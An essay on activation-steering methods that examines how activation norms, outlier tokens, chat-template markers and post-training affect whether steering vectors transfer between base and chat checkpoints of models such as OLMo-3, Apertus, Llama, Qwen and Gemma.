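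The formula assumes that layers normalize their inputs. Not every architecture does this, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues do not describe where OLMo-3 normalizes. The formula also uses an average norm, μ, in place of each token's own norm. They measured μ at the last token of the prompt but added the vector at the response tokens, whose norms may differ.

The error from using an average norm depends on the model. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports that, on questions about common misconceptions, the standard deviation of last-token norms in Llama-3.1-8B was between 1.7% and 8% of the mean from layer 3 onward. At 8%, a nominal coefficient of 0.40 is between about 0.37 and 0.43 for activations within one standard deviation of the mean, which is harmless. The spread was wider in some layers of Gemma-2-2B and GPT-OSS-20B, and in many models a few tokens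 have activations large enough to distort any average that includes them. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) avoid the average by scaling the push to the norm of each token they steer.

### Why norms grow with depth and with training

Within one model, the norm of the residual stream usually grows from layer to layer. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL, which compounds to almost a factor of five between layers 5 and 41. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports 7.7% per layer in Gemma-2-2B and 32.6% in Qwen3-8B-Base, over the layers it analyses. At the Qwen rate, taking μ from an adjacent layer would make the dose wrong by roughly a third.

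Some growth is expected because layers only add to the residual stream, as *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) points out. But updates of constant size would not produce exponential growth, so the updates must also get larger. Heimersheim and Turner found that the attention weights in GPT-2 XL grow with depth at about the rate needed to explain this, and that feed-forward networks in layers 30 to 43 produce steadily larger outputs even from random inputs of a fixed size.

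Their favoured explanation is that a layer can't easily erase what earlier layers wrote. Each layer receives only a normalized copy of the stream, which doesn't show how large a vector would be needed to cancel an old one exactly. Writing new information 4.5% larger at each layer is easier, and over many layers the new information outweighs the old. This growth is only a tendency, since they also found models in which the norm falls over some layers.

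Depth therefore matters even when a steering vector is added at the right strength, because the vector keeps its length while the norm of the residual stream grows. At 4.5% growth per layer, a vector added at 40% of the norm is down to about 26% ten layers later, unless the layers in between amplify it.

Growth over training has a different cause. If every layer normalizes its input, doubling everything that the embeddings and layers write to the stream leaves the model's predictions almost unchanged. For this reason, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes the size of the stream as close to free in the forward pass. Training does little to constrain the overall scale, so it can drift. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) finds that the outputs of attention and feed-forward networks keep growing in the later stages of training, and attributes the growth to this drift.

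*Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020) found that the norm of the weights grew with the square root of the number of training steps, and faster in later layers, across 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a 220-million-parameter language model. Larger weights make larger activations likely but don't guarantee them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues plotted the average activation norms for OLMo-3 and found large differences between checkpoints, especially among the early ones.

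This drift can create a false trend in a transfer experiment. Suppose two checkpoints represent a trait identically, except that every activation is three times as long in the later one, with a norm of 60 instead of 20. The raw difference of means is then also three times as long in the later checkpoint, for example 15 instead of 5.

If activations have a norm of 20 in an earlier checkpoint and 60 in a later one, raw vectors with norms of 5 and 15 work equally well in their own checkpoints at a coefficient of 1, because each is a quarter of the activation norm. When the vectors are swapped, the later vector is 75% of the activation norm in the earlier checkpoint, while the earlier vector is only 8% of it in the later checkpoint. If a researcher adds raw vectors from a series of checkpoints to one target, those from high-norm checkpoints will therefore look stronger even if their directions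 are no better. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) raises the same objection to comparisons between models of different sizes, and also replaces the raw vector with a unit vector scaled to the residual norm.

Longer source vectors can't explain the steadily growing effects in the persona study, because it divides each vector by its norm, ‖v‖. The refusal test by Du and colleagues is more vulnerable to differences in norm because it used a coefficient of 1. Larger activation norms in the Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat model could explain why the base model's vector seemed too weak there.

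### Norm changes in post-training

It is hard to find out whether chat models generally have larger norms than their base models, because published work on steering rarely gives the average norm before and after post-training. Aparin and Gaintseva come closest, since their seven models include both the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, but they report how much norms vary within each model. In the middle and later layers, this variation was fairly small for the Llama and Qwen models and much larger for Gemma. Those results help to decide whether an average norm is a reasonable reference value, but they don't show whether post-training changed the average. Anyone who has both checkpoints can measure that change with a few hundred prompts, and a transfer study should report it next to the coefficients.

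Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, found that "activation intensity" tends to rise when reinforcement learning follows SFT. Activation intensity sounds like the missing measurement, but it is a different quantity. In a Mistral 7B model solving competition mathematics problems, it rose by about 13% in the condition with the longest excerpts. It did not rise consistently after DPO.

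Activation intensity is the average absolute value of attribution scores. Zhang and colleagues computed a score for every connection in the network, estimating how much removing that connection would change the model's loss. The score is −g·o, where o is the vector the earlier component writes and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream the later component reads.

This score can stay the same while the norms change. If training doubled every vector in the stream of a model that normalizes each layer's input, o would double. But the normalized inputs would be the same, so a change of a given size in the stream would affect the loss half as much. g would therefore halve, and the product would stay the same. So a rise in activation intensity is no reason to use a larger steering coefficient.

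### The same ratio is not always the same dose

Moskvoretskii and colleagues write that taking μ from the steered model keeps a fixed c comparable between base and instruct targets. In practice they retuned it for the instruct models. These are the relative coefficients they used:

| Model and trait | Base checkpoints | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, evil | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Apertus, evil | 0.2 up to 4.2 trillion tokens, then 0.5 | 0.3 |
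| Apertus, sycophantic | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Apertus, impolite | 0.15 | 0.7 |

If the ratio captured everything about the dose, no retuning would be needed. The evil vector in OLMo-3 needed almost none. In Apertus, the sycophancy vector needed 2.5 times the ratio, and the impoliteness vector needed almost five times. If the impoliteness vector is at right angles to the activation, that increase means turning the activation by 35 degrees, where 9 degrees had been enough.

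The ratio also varied within pretraining. An evil coefficient of 0.5 made the earliest Apertus checkpoints incoherent, so the researchers used 0.2 for those and 0.5 for later ones, then joined the two series. A rise in the evil effect from the first series to the second may therefore come from the larger coefficient.

This doesn't affect the main result, because the target and the coefficient stay fixed and only the source checkpoint changes. It doesn't matter whether a coefficient of 0.5 means the same thing in another model.

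Comparisons between targets are less reliable. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that post-training suppressed the traits less in Apertus than in OLMo-3, except for evil, and suggest that the Apertus instruct model may be easier to steer. But in that model, the traits that kept their effect were also steered more strongly. Sycophancy and impoliteness had coefficients of 0.5 and 0.7, while evil had 0.3. The coefficients were chosen to preserve coherence, so evil steering may break the text at a lower strength. Even so, we can't tell from this result whether the early evil vectors lost their meaning for the Apertus instruct model or were just too short. Running the same range of coefficients on both the base and the instruct model would distinguish these explanations.

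It is also unclear why an instruct model should need a larger ratio at all. One possibility is that its activations start further from the trait. Let a be the cosine between the activation and the steering direction before the push. Afterwards, the cosine is

(a + c) / √(1 + 2ac + c²).

If activations start at a right angle to the trait vector (a = 0), a coefficient of c = 0.4 gives a cosine of 0.37. If post-training has moved ordinary replies away from the trait, so that a = −0.2, the same coefficient gives only 0.20, and reaching 0.37 takes a coefficient of about 0.59. This could plausibly explain modest retuning of the coefficient, but probably not the retuning for impoliteness in Apertus. Raising the coefficient from 0.15 to 0.7 this way would require a starting cosine of about −0.58 (if the base model starts at zero and both models have to end at the same cosine), which seems far too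 large for a single trait.

Another possible explanation is where the researchers measured μ. The last token of a chat prompt usually belongs to the template. If its norm were a third of the norm of ordinary response tokens, a nominal coefficient of 0.7 would be about 0.23 relative to those tokens. Alternatively, the base vector may line up only partly with the direction the instruct model uses, so much of the added vector has little effect. Or post-training may have made the model resist the trait, which is the explanation a safety researcher would care about most. The coefficients alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

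Vectors can also differ in how much they reduce coherence at the same ratio. In OLMo-3, the evil vectors from character descriptions and from stories had almost the same average effect, 12.8 and 12.2 points, but average coherence was 56.0 with the description vector and 71.6 with the story vector.

Researchers can instead set the dose by how much activations naturally vary along the direction. *Represented but misread* uses the standard deviation of the activations within a class, such as true statements, as its unit. A push of two standard deviations then stays near the range that the model produces on its own, whatever the overall norm. Luo and colleagues matched their random control vectors on how much they changed predictions for unrelated text, and the same method could be used to match doses across checkpoints. Neither unit is obviously the right one, and a transfer result that depends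 on which one a researcher picks isn't strong.

### When the target itself becomes easier or harder to steer

Even if the steering dose were matched perfectly, the raw effects would not be comparable, because checkpoints can differ in how much they respond to any steering toward a behaviour. *Represented but misread* reports a clear case in OLMo 2 7B. On negated statements, a push of two standard deviations at layer 21, along the direction separating the classes, shifted the base model's answers by 0.09 nats (units of log probability) and the SFT model's by 1.07. The SFT model responded far more even though it represented the distinction about as clearly as the base model. Its average activations for the two classes were slightly closer together, at 7.7 standard deviations apart instead of 9.5.

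In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) steered OLMo-3-7B toward honesty and dishonesty at each stage of training. The method modifies the model's weights through a small adapter, so the results aren't directly comparable with those from adding a vector. Clark trained the adapter on 800 pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether they call the model honest or dishonest, then tested it on 1,360 moral dilemmas. The score rewards answers that flip in the intended direction, subtracts those that flip the wrong way, and penalizes changes on unrelated questions, such as the model's favourite colour.

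OLMo-3 has two post-training branches, one for ordinary chat and one for long reasoning. The base model scored 0.0. In the chat branch, the score fell from 1.8 after SFT to 0.6 after DPO and 0.3 in the final model. In the reasoning branch, it fell from 4.2 to 1.2 and then rose to 6.4.

These scores are small. The same method reached 31.2 on Gemma-3-1B, and Clark reports a typical standard deviation of 5 to 7 between random seeds, which is as large as the biggest difference here. The base model's zero is also ambiguous, because the score can't go below zero and a base model may not react to being called honest in a prompt. So I would not put much weight on any single step, or on the hypothesis that safety training installs filters that block steering. But the decline at DPO in both branches fits the persona study, where evil and sycophancy also lost strength at that stage.

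A transfer test needs the native vector because the transferred vector's effect alone can't show whether the relevant direction changed or the model became harder to steer. Suppose a base vector raises a trait score by 30 points in an SFT model and by 10 in the DPO model trained from it. If the native vectors raise it by 33 and 11, the base direction still works nearly as well as the native one after DPO, but the model became harder to steer. If they raise it by 33 and 30, DPO changed which direction best steers the trait.

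Moskvoretskii and colleagues also steered each post-trained model with its own (native) vectors. The effects of the native evil and sycophancy vectors weakened at the DPO stage, as did those of the transferred vectors. This suggests that DPO made OLMo-3 less responsive to steering toward these traits rather than replacing the directions. Dividing the transferred effect by the native effect at each stage, with the same coefficient for both, would test this more directly.

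A failed transfer is uninformative when the native vector doesn't work either. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied how the OLMo-3 chat models handle carries in addition. Linear probes read the carry from the activations about equally well after SFT and after RLVR. But steering along a probe's direction did not reliably change the carry in the model the probe came from. Copying activations from a problem with the opposite carry also failed, in all 64 test pairs.

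## Tokens with very large activations, and how they distort the choice of steering strength

Scaling a steering vector to the target's activation norm works only if that norm is typical of the tokens that receive the vector. In many models, a few tokens have activation norms tens or hundreds of times larger than the rest, and an average that includes them isn't typical of any token. These tokens caused problems in a 2024 experiment that moved sparse autoencoders between base and chat models.

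A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of those directions. To test one, researchers replace the model's original activations with the rewritten ones and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

If an autoencoder trained on the base model also works on the chat model, that is broader evidence of continuity than one steering vector can give, because the autoencoder's dictionary covers many directions. This result doesn't show that each direction still has the same effect on behaviour.

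The researchers trained separate autoencoders on the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B, using the residual stream at a middle layer and text from the Pile. On Mistral's chat model, the base autoencoder preserved predictions almost as well as the chat autoencoder did, although it used more directions per token. The results for Qwen were similar.

Those results leave out the tokens with the largest norms, because an autoencoder from one checkpoint could not reconstruct them in the other. These tokens made up well under 1% of the text, but errors in reconstructing them affected later predictions. The table shows how many tokens exceeded a norm cutoff shared by both checkpoints in each pair. A beginning-of-sequence token is a marker placed before the text.

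| Checkpoint | Outliers per 100,000 tokens | Which tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B base | 49 | all beginning-of-sequence |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | 169 | 29% beginning-of-sequence, 71% within the first ten positions |
| Mistral-7B base | 187 | 63% beginning-of-sequence, 26% first newline, 11% paragraph symbols |
| Mistral-7B chat | 219 | 53% beginning-of-sequence, 46% newlines |
| Gemma v1 2B base | 189 | all beginning-of-sequence |
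| Gemma v1 2B chat | 189 | all beginning-of-sequence |

Chat tuning hardly changed the number of outliers at the beginning-of-sequence token, though their percentage of the total fell. There are about 49 in both Qwen checkpoints, and 118 and 116 in the Mistral ones. In Qwen, chat tuning added about 120 outliers at other early tokens. In Mistral, it roughly doubled the number of newline outliers, from 49 to 101, while paragraph symbols were no longer outliers.

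Gemma's outlier tokens were the same before and after chat tuning, but its autoencoders did not transfer even with those tokens removed. The researchers attribute this to the weights of the two checkpoints, which differ far more than is usual for a base and chat pair. A better estimate of the norm would not fix a transfer test on such a pair, because the mismatch affects ordinary tokens too.

For Mistral, further training the base autoencoder on only 5 million tokens of chat activations repaired the mismatch, making it about as good as one trained from scratch on 800 million, with the outliers included. But most of this testing used plain text. On about 50 instructions with replies from Mistral's chat model, both autoencoders did worse, though the base one still performed similarly to the other.

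### Massive activations

The extra length usually comes from one or two coordinates. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call a coordinate massive if its absolute value is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median in the same layer. In Llama 2 7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. A short sentence had at most four massive coordinates out of about 40,000. They were always in the same two dimensions, at the first token and the first full stop or newline.

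A vector's norm is at least the size of its largest coordinate, so one of those tokens had a norm above 2,600. An ordinary token in that model has 4,096 coordinates of typical size 0.2, which gives a norm of about 20 if the values follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution. The massive coordinates appear at layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30 of 32, so switching to a different middle layer doesn't avoid them.

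The affected tokens vary by model. In Llama 2 13B, only the first token has massive coordinates, whatever the word is. In Mixtral-8x7B, punctuation and words such as "and" and "of" can have them too.

Sun and colleagues tested what these coordinates do by changing them at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero in Llama 2 7B destroyed the model's ability to predict text and cut its average accuracy on five question sets from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average over 100 texts changed almost nothing. The model therefore depends heavily on these values, but they carry little information about the particular text. The model directs much of its attention to these tokens, which add nearly the same vector to every later token.

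The norm of such a token therefore carries little information about how the model represents honesty, refusal or anything else in the prompt. A steering vector of ordinary size also barely affects the token, since adding a vector of length 8 turns an activation of norm 5,000 by less than a tenth of a degree.

### What post-training changes

Sun and colleagues compared several Llama 2 and Mistral models with their instruction-tuned versions and found massive activations of about the same size in about the same places, except in Mixtral, where they disappeared from newlines after tuning. In the autoencoder study, newline outliers became more common in Mistral-7B. These results don't contradict each other, because Mixtral and Mistral-7B are different models and counting tokens above a norm cutoff is different from inspecting coordinates in a few sentences. But they make it risky to assume that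 outliers stay in the same places after tuning.

In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 27 checkpoints on the same 5,000 texts and recorded the largest absolute activation in each network. They compared base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 at three sizes. At 1.5 billion parameters, the peak was 7,968 in both. At 7 billion it rose from 13,248 to 13,312, and at 32 billion it fell from 30,848 to 22,144. The changes were mainly in late layers, while the high peaks in the middle layers, where most steering takes place, hardly changed.

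The unchanged peak is reassuring for Qwen2.5, but the average norm could still have changed, because it also depends on how many tokens have high norms. In Qwen 1.5, the number of tokens above the cutoff more than tripled after chat tuning.

Peak activations also change during pretraining. Chen and colleagues found that the peak in Ling-mini rose from 7,648 at 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 at 20 trillion. Peaks vary much more between model families, from 132 in one Qwen3.5 model to 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B. An averaging method that is harmless in one family can therefore give badly wrong results in another.

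The position of massive activations can also depend on whether the prompt starts with a beginning-of-sequence token. Sun and colleagues normally ran their models without one. When they added it, the massive activations in the two Llama 2 models they tested stayed where they were, but some of those in Mixtral moved onto the new token. If the chat template includes this token and the plain prompt for the base model doesn't, the massive activations can differ between the two runs for reasons unrelated to post-training.

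### How one token changes the dose

Suppose that a researcher measures activation norms on 200 tokens. Of these, 199 have a norm of 20 and one has a norm of 5,000. The mean is

(199 × 20 + 5,000) / 200 = 44.9,

and the root mean square, which squares the norms before averaging them, is

√((199 × 20² + 5,000²) / 200) ≈ 354.

The researcher then scales the steering vector to a length of 0.4 times the reference norm. The table shows the effect on an ordinary token whose activation is at right angles to the vector.

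| Reference norm | Value | Length of push | Turn of an ordinary token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median over tokens | 20 | 8 | 22° |
| Last prompt token, if ordinary | 20 | 8 | 22° |
| Mean over tokens | 44.9 | 18 | 42° |
| Root mean square over tokens | 354 | 142 | 82° |
| Each token's own norm | 20 or 5,000 | 8 or 2,000 | 22° |

A paper would report all five rows as a relative coefficient of 0.4. If the reference norm is the root mean square, the added vector is seven times as long as the activation it changes, and the output will probably be nonsense. A researcher might conclude that the target model can't be steered with the transferred vector, when the only problem is the choice of reference norm.

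The mean also depends on the length of the prompt. With one outlier in 50 tokens instead of 200, the mean rises to about 120. Suppose the base model gets plain 50-token prompts, and the chat model gets the same questions inside a template and a system prompt, 200 tokens in all. Even if every ordinary activation is identical in the two checkpoints, the steering vector added to the base model will be 2.7 times as long. Its effect could easily be mistaken for a difference in how steerable the checkpoints are.

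If both checkpoints have the same outliers and the researcher uses prompts of equal length, most of the error cancels when comparing them. The error can return if the number of outliers changes, as it does in Qwen 1.5. If all the outliers had a norm of 5,000 and all other tokens a norm of 20, going from 49 to 169 outliers per 100,000 tokens would raise the mean from 22.4 to 28.4 and the root mean square from 112 to 207. The real norms were surely less uniform, but post-training could still change the steering strength without changing the activations of ordinary tokens.

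*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports two different mean activation norms for Qwen3-1.7B at layer 20, where the steering was applied. The mean was about 1,577 over all prompt tokens, including the template, but about 840 over the tokens of the model's answers. A steering vector of length 1,000 is therefore 63% of the first mean and 119% of the second.

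Adding a steering vector with 63% of the average activation norm, at right angles to the activations, should make them about 1.18 times as long. The measured ratio was 1.57, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen attribute the difference to the lower norms of answer tokens. But they also say they averaged this ratio over prompt tokens only. A few very long activations among the prompt tokens would explain the difference better, because they raise the average norm and leave most prompt tokens well below it.

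The sizes fit this explanation. Chen and colleagues measured a peak of 14,208 in Qwen3-1.7B. If one prompt token had about that norm and the others had norms near 840, the mean over an 18-token prompt, a plausible length for a one-line request in a chat template, would be roughly 1,580. This isn't proof, since the peak may be lower at layer 20. Printing the norm of each prompt token would show whether the explanation is right.

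### Which tokens the papers measure

Published steering methods differ a good deal in how exposed they are to this problem. The persona study by Moskvoretskii and colleagues uses the mean norm of the last prompt token, which excludes the first token. This is mostly safe, though many chat templates end in a newline, which is an outlier in some models. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) averages over the response tokens of the contrasting texts. This also excludes the start of the prompt, and has the advantage of measuring the kind of token that the model produces during steering.

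In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) include the first token in their estimate of the activation norm. For each prompt, they average the activation vectors over all tokens and take the norm of that average, then average the norms over prompts. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) similarly uses the norm of the mean activation over all tokens in its dataset.

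The norm of the average activation is smaller than the average norm because ordinary activations point in different directions and partly cancel. An outlier still contributes its full length divided by the number of tokens, which is 25 in the example with 200 tokens. If the ordinary activations cancelled completely, the reference norm would be 25 and would come entirely from the one token that steering hardly affects. In a transcript of several thousand tokens, the outlier's contribution would be small, so the method is safer on long texts than on short prompts.

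Xenos and colleagues set steering strength relative to each token's own norm instead of a shared reference. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) also scales by token, but uses the root mean square of the token's coordinates. This equals the norm divided by the square root of the number of coordinates, so the same steering strength requires a much larger coefficient. In a model with 4,096 coordinates per token, a coefficient of 8 on this scale adds a vector with 12.5% of the token's norm. This measure is easy to confuse with the root mean square over tokens, which none of these papers uses to set steering strength.

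Scaling the steering vector by each token's own norm keeps its relative strength equal across ordinary tokens, but doing so can be risky at the first token. At a coefficient of 0.4, a first token with norm 5,000 would have a vector of length 2,000 added to it. Since the model relies on nearly constant values there, this could disturb every later token that attends to it. *Hidden Commitment* steers only near the end of the prompt and the start of the answer, so it should normally avoid the first token. Anyone who steers the whole prompt should skip the first token and any other outliers they find.

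The median norm over the tokens that will receive the vector seems the best default for comparing checkpoints. Outliers have little effect on it unless they make up a large part of the sample. The mean is easy to report alongside it, and a large gap between the two suggests that a few tokens dominate the mean.

### When outliers get into the vector itself

Large activations can distort the direction of a steering vector as well as its strength. When researchers average activations over whole texts, the first token's weight in each average depends on the text's length. Suppose the texts with the behaviour have 100 tokens, the contrasting texts have 200, and the first token always has the same activation, with norm 5,000. It adds a vector of norm 50 to the first mean and 25 to the second. The difference of means then contains a component of norm 25 that reflects only text length and is larger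 than an ordinary activation.

In a transfer study, a component from massive activations could make a vector look preserved. Massive activations tend to survive instruction tuning, so the base and chat vectors would both contain this component and could have a high cosine similarity even if they shared nothing else. Xenos and colleagues average over all prompt tokens to build their vectors, so this problem can affect their extraction, though not their steering strength. Their method then filters out directions along which the contrasting texts also vary, which may remove much of the artefact. A simpler way to avoid it is to extract at the last prompt token or average only over the answer.

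### Norms that explode during training

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) encountered a norm problem caused by training with injected activations. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain language about activations from another model. Its prompt contains question marks as placeholders, and the researchers insert the activations at those positions after one of the oracle's first layers.

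At first, they injected activations by replacing the oracle's own activation at each placeholder. During training, the norms of the activations being replaced grew 20-fold with injection after the first layer and 100,000-fold with injection after the second. The 100,000-fold growth occurred in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Injecting after the first layer would have avoided this larger growth, but in Llama 3.3 70B it gave 1–11% lower scores on the evaluation tasks.

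Their remedy was to add the activation instead, after scaling it to the norm already present:

h → h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder and v is the injected one. This is a relative coefficient of 1 with each token's own norm as the reference. If the vectors are at right angles, it turns h by 45 degrees and makes it about 1.4 times as long.

This probably helps because replacement discards the oracle's own activation, so training does little to keep that activation's size reasonable. Addition leaves it in the sum, where an extreme value can do harm. Replacement can still work, though. The version for Claude Haiku 3.5 replaces the activation at the earliest layer with a vector scaled to a constant length, and it trains all the weights instead of a small adapter.

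Ordinary steering can't cause this kind of growth because it doesn't train the target model. If someone trains an adapter or another component around an injected vector, growth is a risk again, and the norms at the injected positions need monitoring throughout training.

Norm matching also made it practical to use activations from different layers and checkpoints without choosing a coefficient for each. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles only on activations from the original instruct models, then applied them to fine-tuned descendants. One test used Gemma 2 9B models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals.

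Norm matching discards the length of the injected vector. This matters most when the vector is a difference between two checkpoints' activations, which Karvonen and colleagues also gave their oracles. If fine-tuning barely changed the activations on a prompt, the difference may be mostly noise, but norm matching enlarges it to the same size as a strong signal. Researchers should therefore record the vector's original length, as a fraction of the activation norm, before rescaling it.

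## Chat-template tokens and the Assistant Axis in base models

A steering vector with the right norm can still fail if the target model can't process the surrounding prompt properly. Base models often have this problem with chat templates, because a template's special tokens can be in the vocabulary without having appeared in the training text. This can spoil a transfer test when a researcher extracts a vector at a template token or steers a base model inside the template.

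### How a token stays untrained

Developers fix the vocabulary before pretraining and usually reserve some entries so that they can add a chat format later. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains what happens to entries that never occur in the training text.

Each vocabulary entry has an input embedding, which starts the residual stream, and an output embedding, whose dot product with the final activation gives that entry's score as the next token. When the two are separate, as in most models, training changes the input embedding only when its token appears in the text, apart from weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, for example, each step multiplies the input embedding of a token that never appears by 0.99997. About 5% of its length is left after 100,000 steps, and about 0.01% after 300,000.

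Output embeddings change even when the token never appears, because training lowers the score of every wrong answer. For a token i that is never correct, plain gradient descent changes the output embedding by

−η·pᵢ·x

at each step, where η is the learning rate, pᵢ is the probability the model gave the token, and x is the final activation. All unused tokens therefore drift away from the average final activation, and their embeddings end up pointing in nearly the same direction.

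The way to detect an untrained token depends on whether the model has separate matrices for input and output embeddings. If it does, a very short input embedding suggests that the token is untrained. Some models, including the first Gemma models, use one matrix for both, and the output-side updates keep unused embeddings from shrinking. For those models, Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused and measure the suspect token's cosine similarity to that average.

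In a version of OLMo whose training text is public, both measures closely followed how often each token had occurred in that text. But a fixed cutoff for embedding length won't work for every model. Pythia's developers applied weight decay only to weights in use, so its unused embeddings are short but not close to zero. It is safer to compare a template marker with known unused tokens in the same model.

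Land and Bartolo also prompted models to repeat each suspect token and counted it as confirmed under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%. This check can mislead for markers that appear in a model's input but that it never has to output. In Jamba, the embedding of the start-of-text token shows clear signs of training, yet the token's probability never exceeded about one in 100 million. A marker that opens the user's turn could behave the same way, so the input embedding is better evidence of whether it was trained.

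### Llama 3, Qwen and why families differ

Llama 3 8B is the clearest documented case of a base model with untrained chat-template tokens. Its template puts the role name between two header markers and ends each turn with a third marker. According to *Llama 3 8B fixed special embedding*, a repaired copy of the base model, the original weights for all three markers are zero. PyTorch's documentation also describes the base model's additional special tokens as untrained and recommends a different prompt format for that model.

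These warnings mostly concern fine-tuning. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2024), the developer Daniel Han warned that using the instruct template on the base model can produce invalid gradients. The problem is easier to miss in steering, which computes no gradients and so can run without an error message.

In the first layer, attention compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. Llama's attention has no bias terms, so a marker with a zero embedding produces a zero query and attends equally to everything before it. Its first attention update is therefore an average over the preceding text. The three markers also start out identical, so the base model can distinguish them only by context. This is still true in the repaired copy, which gives all three the same new embedding, the mean over the other tokens.

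The base model can still process the rest of the template, because role names such as "user" and "assistant" are ordinary words and the blank lines between them also appear in ordinary text. It may therefore produce sensible answers even if it hasn't learned what the template's markers mean.

Qwen's *Key Concepts* documentation for the Qwen3 generation describes base models as ones that "do not know the predefined chat template". But the Qwen 1.5 0.5B base model, from an earlier generation, worked normally with its official template in the refusal experiments. Developers may have put conversations into the pretraining text of one generation and not the other. It is also possible that the 0.5B model relied on the role names rather than the template's markers. Replacing the markers with reserved tokens known to be unused would test this. If the answers stay the same, the model wasn't relying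 on the markers.

Markers can also get into pretraining data by accident. Land and Bartolo often found that tokens they expected to be untrained had some training, probably because code and guides about language models contain them as text. Whether this text trains the special token depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If it splits a written-out marker into ordinary pieces, the model learns about the spelling but not the special token. The release date and model family therefore can't show whether the special token was trained, so a researcher should check the embeddings of the particular checkpoint.

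### Reading a vector at a template token

Many refusal vectors are computed from activations at the template tokens after the instruction, where the chat model has processed the whole request and is about to answer. All activations at a given template token start from the same embedding, so a difference of means cancels it. An untrained embedding therefore can't appear directly in the vector.

In a chat model, training can shape the embedding of a chat-template marker so that attention at that position collects whatever matters for the reply. In the Llama 3 8B base model, the marker's activation starts at zero, so attention in the first layer averages over the whole prompt, including its subject. Later layers can be more selective because the activation is no longer zero. But a vector from this position may capture mostly what harmful requests are about, even if the base model represents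 refusal more clearly somewhere else. A similar problem may lower the cosine between the OLMo-3 base and instruct refusal directions. Extracting both directions again in plain text would show by how much.

Even in a chat model, moving the extraction point by a few tokens can change what the vector represents. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues found that chat models represent harmfulness most clearly at the last token of the instruction and refusal at the last template token after it. Steering with the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing whether they judged the instructions harmful.

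This can mislead anyone comparing a base model in plain text with a chat model in its template. The last token of the prompt may be the end of the instruction in the base model, but it is the end of the template in the chat model. The base vector could then represent harmfulness and the chat vector refusal. A low cosine or a failed transfer between them would be weak evidence about the effects of post-training, since the two vectors could differ just as much within the chat model.

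A researcher can check this by extracting a vector at each position in each checkpoint. For the base model, the colon after a plain "Assistant:" label can stand in for the final template token. If the harmfulness vectors match across checkpoints and the refusal vectors don't, post-training probably changed how the model decides to refuse more than how it recognizes harm.

### Chat-specific features on template tokens

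The evidence on refusal concerns one behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, looked for everything that chat tuning added at the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They used a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It reads both models' activations on the same text and reconstructs them as

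base activation ≈ Σ fⱼ·bⱼ + constant
chat activation ≈ Σ fⱼ·cⱼ + constant,

where fⱼ is how strongly feature j is active, bⱼ is its direction in the base model and cⱼ is its direction in the chat model. If bⱼ is close to zero and cⱼ is not, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

That conclusion depends on how researchers train the crosscoder. The original method penalizes the lengths of the directions, which can push bⱼ to zero even when the base model has the feature. It can also split a shared feature into two, one for each model. Minder and colleagues checked each supposedly chat-only feature by measuring how well its chat direction explained the base model's activations. The original method produced 3,176 such features, and about two thirds failed this check. A method that keeps a limited number of the most active features produced 134, of which one failed.

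Of these 134 features, from a dictionary of 73,728, 40% (about 54) fired mainly on template tokens. Others responded to things like false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings and several kinds of harmful request.

The causal test replaced activations instead of adding a vector. Minder and colleagues ran both models on 512 chats and passed the base model's middle-layer activations to the remaining layers of the chat model. They used KL divergence to measure how far the predictions moved from the chat model's usual ones (0 means no change). In another version, they kept the chat model's own activations at template tokens and used the base model's at all other tokens.

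With the template tokens kept, the divergence was 0.239 over full replies and 0.507 over the first nine scored tokens, which excluded the first token of the reply. This matched or slightly beat adding the more chat-specific half of the selected features to the base activations at every token, which had closed 50% of the gap on the early tokens. Judging from this layer alone, the few template tokens in each chat account for about half of the difference at the start of a reply.

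The result supports the idea that chat tuning stores much of the assistant's behaviour at these positions, but it has another possible cause. If the Gemma base model can't process the template correctly, its activations there are poor input for the chat model's later layers, whatever chat tuning changed elsewhere. Restoring the chat model's activations fixes that mismatch too. Those activations also contain information about the request from the chat model's earlier layers, so the test restores much more than the meaning of the markers.

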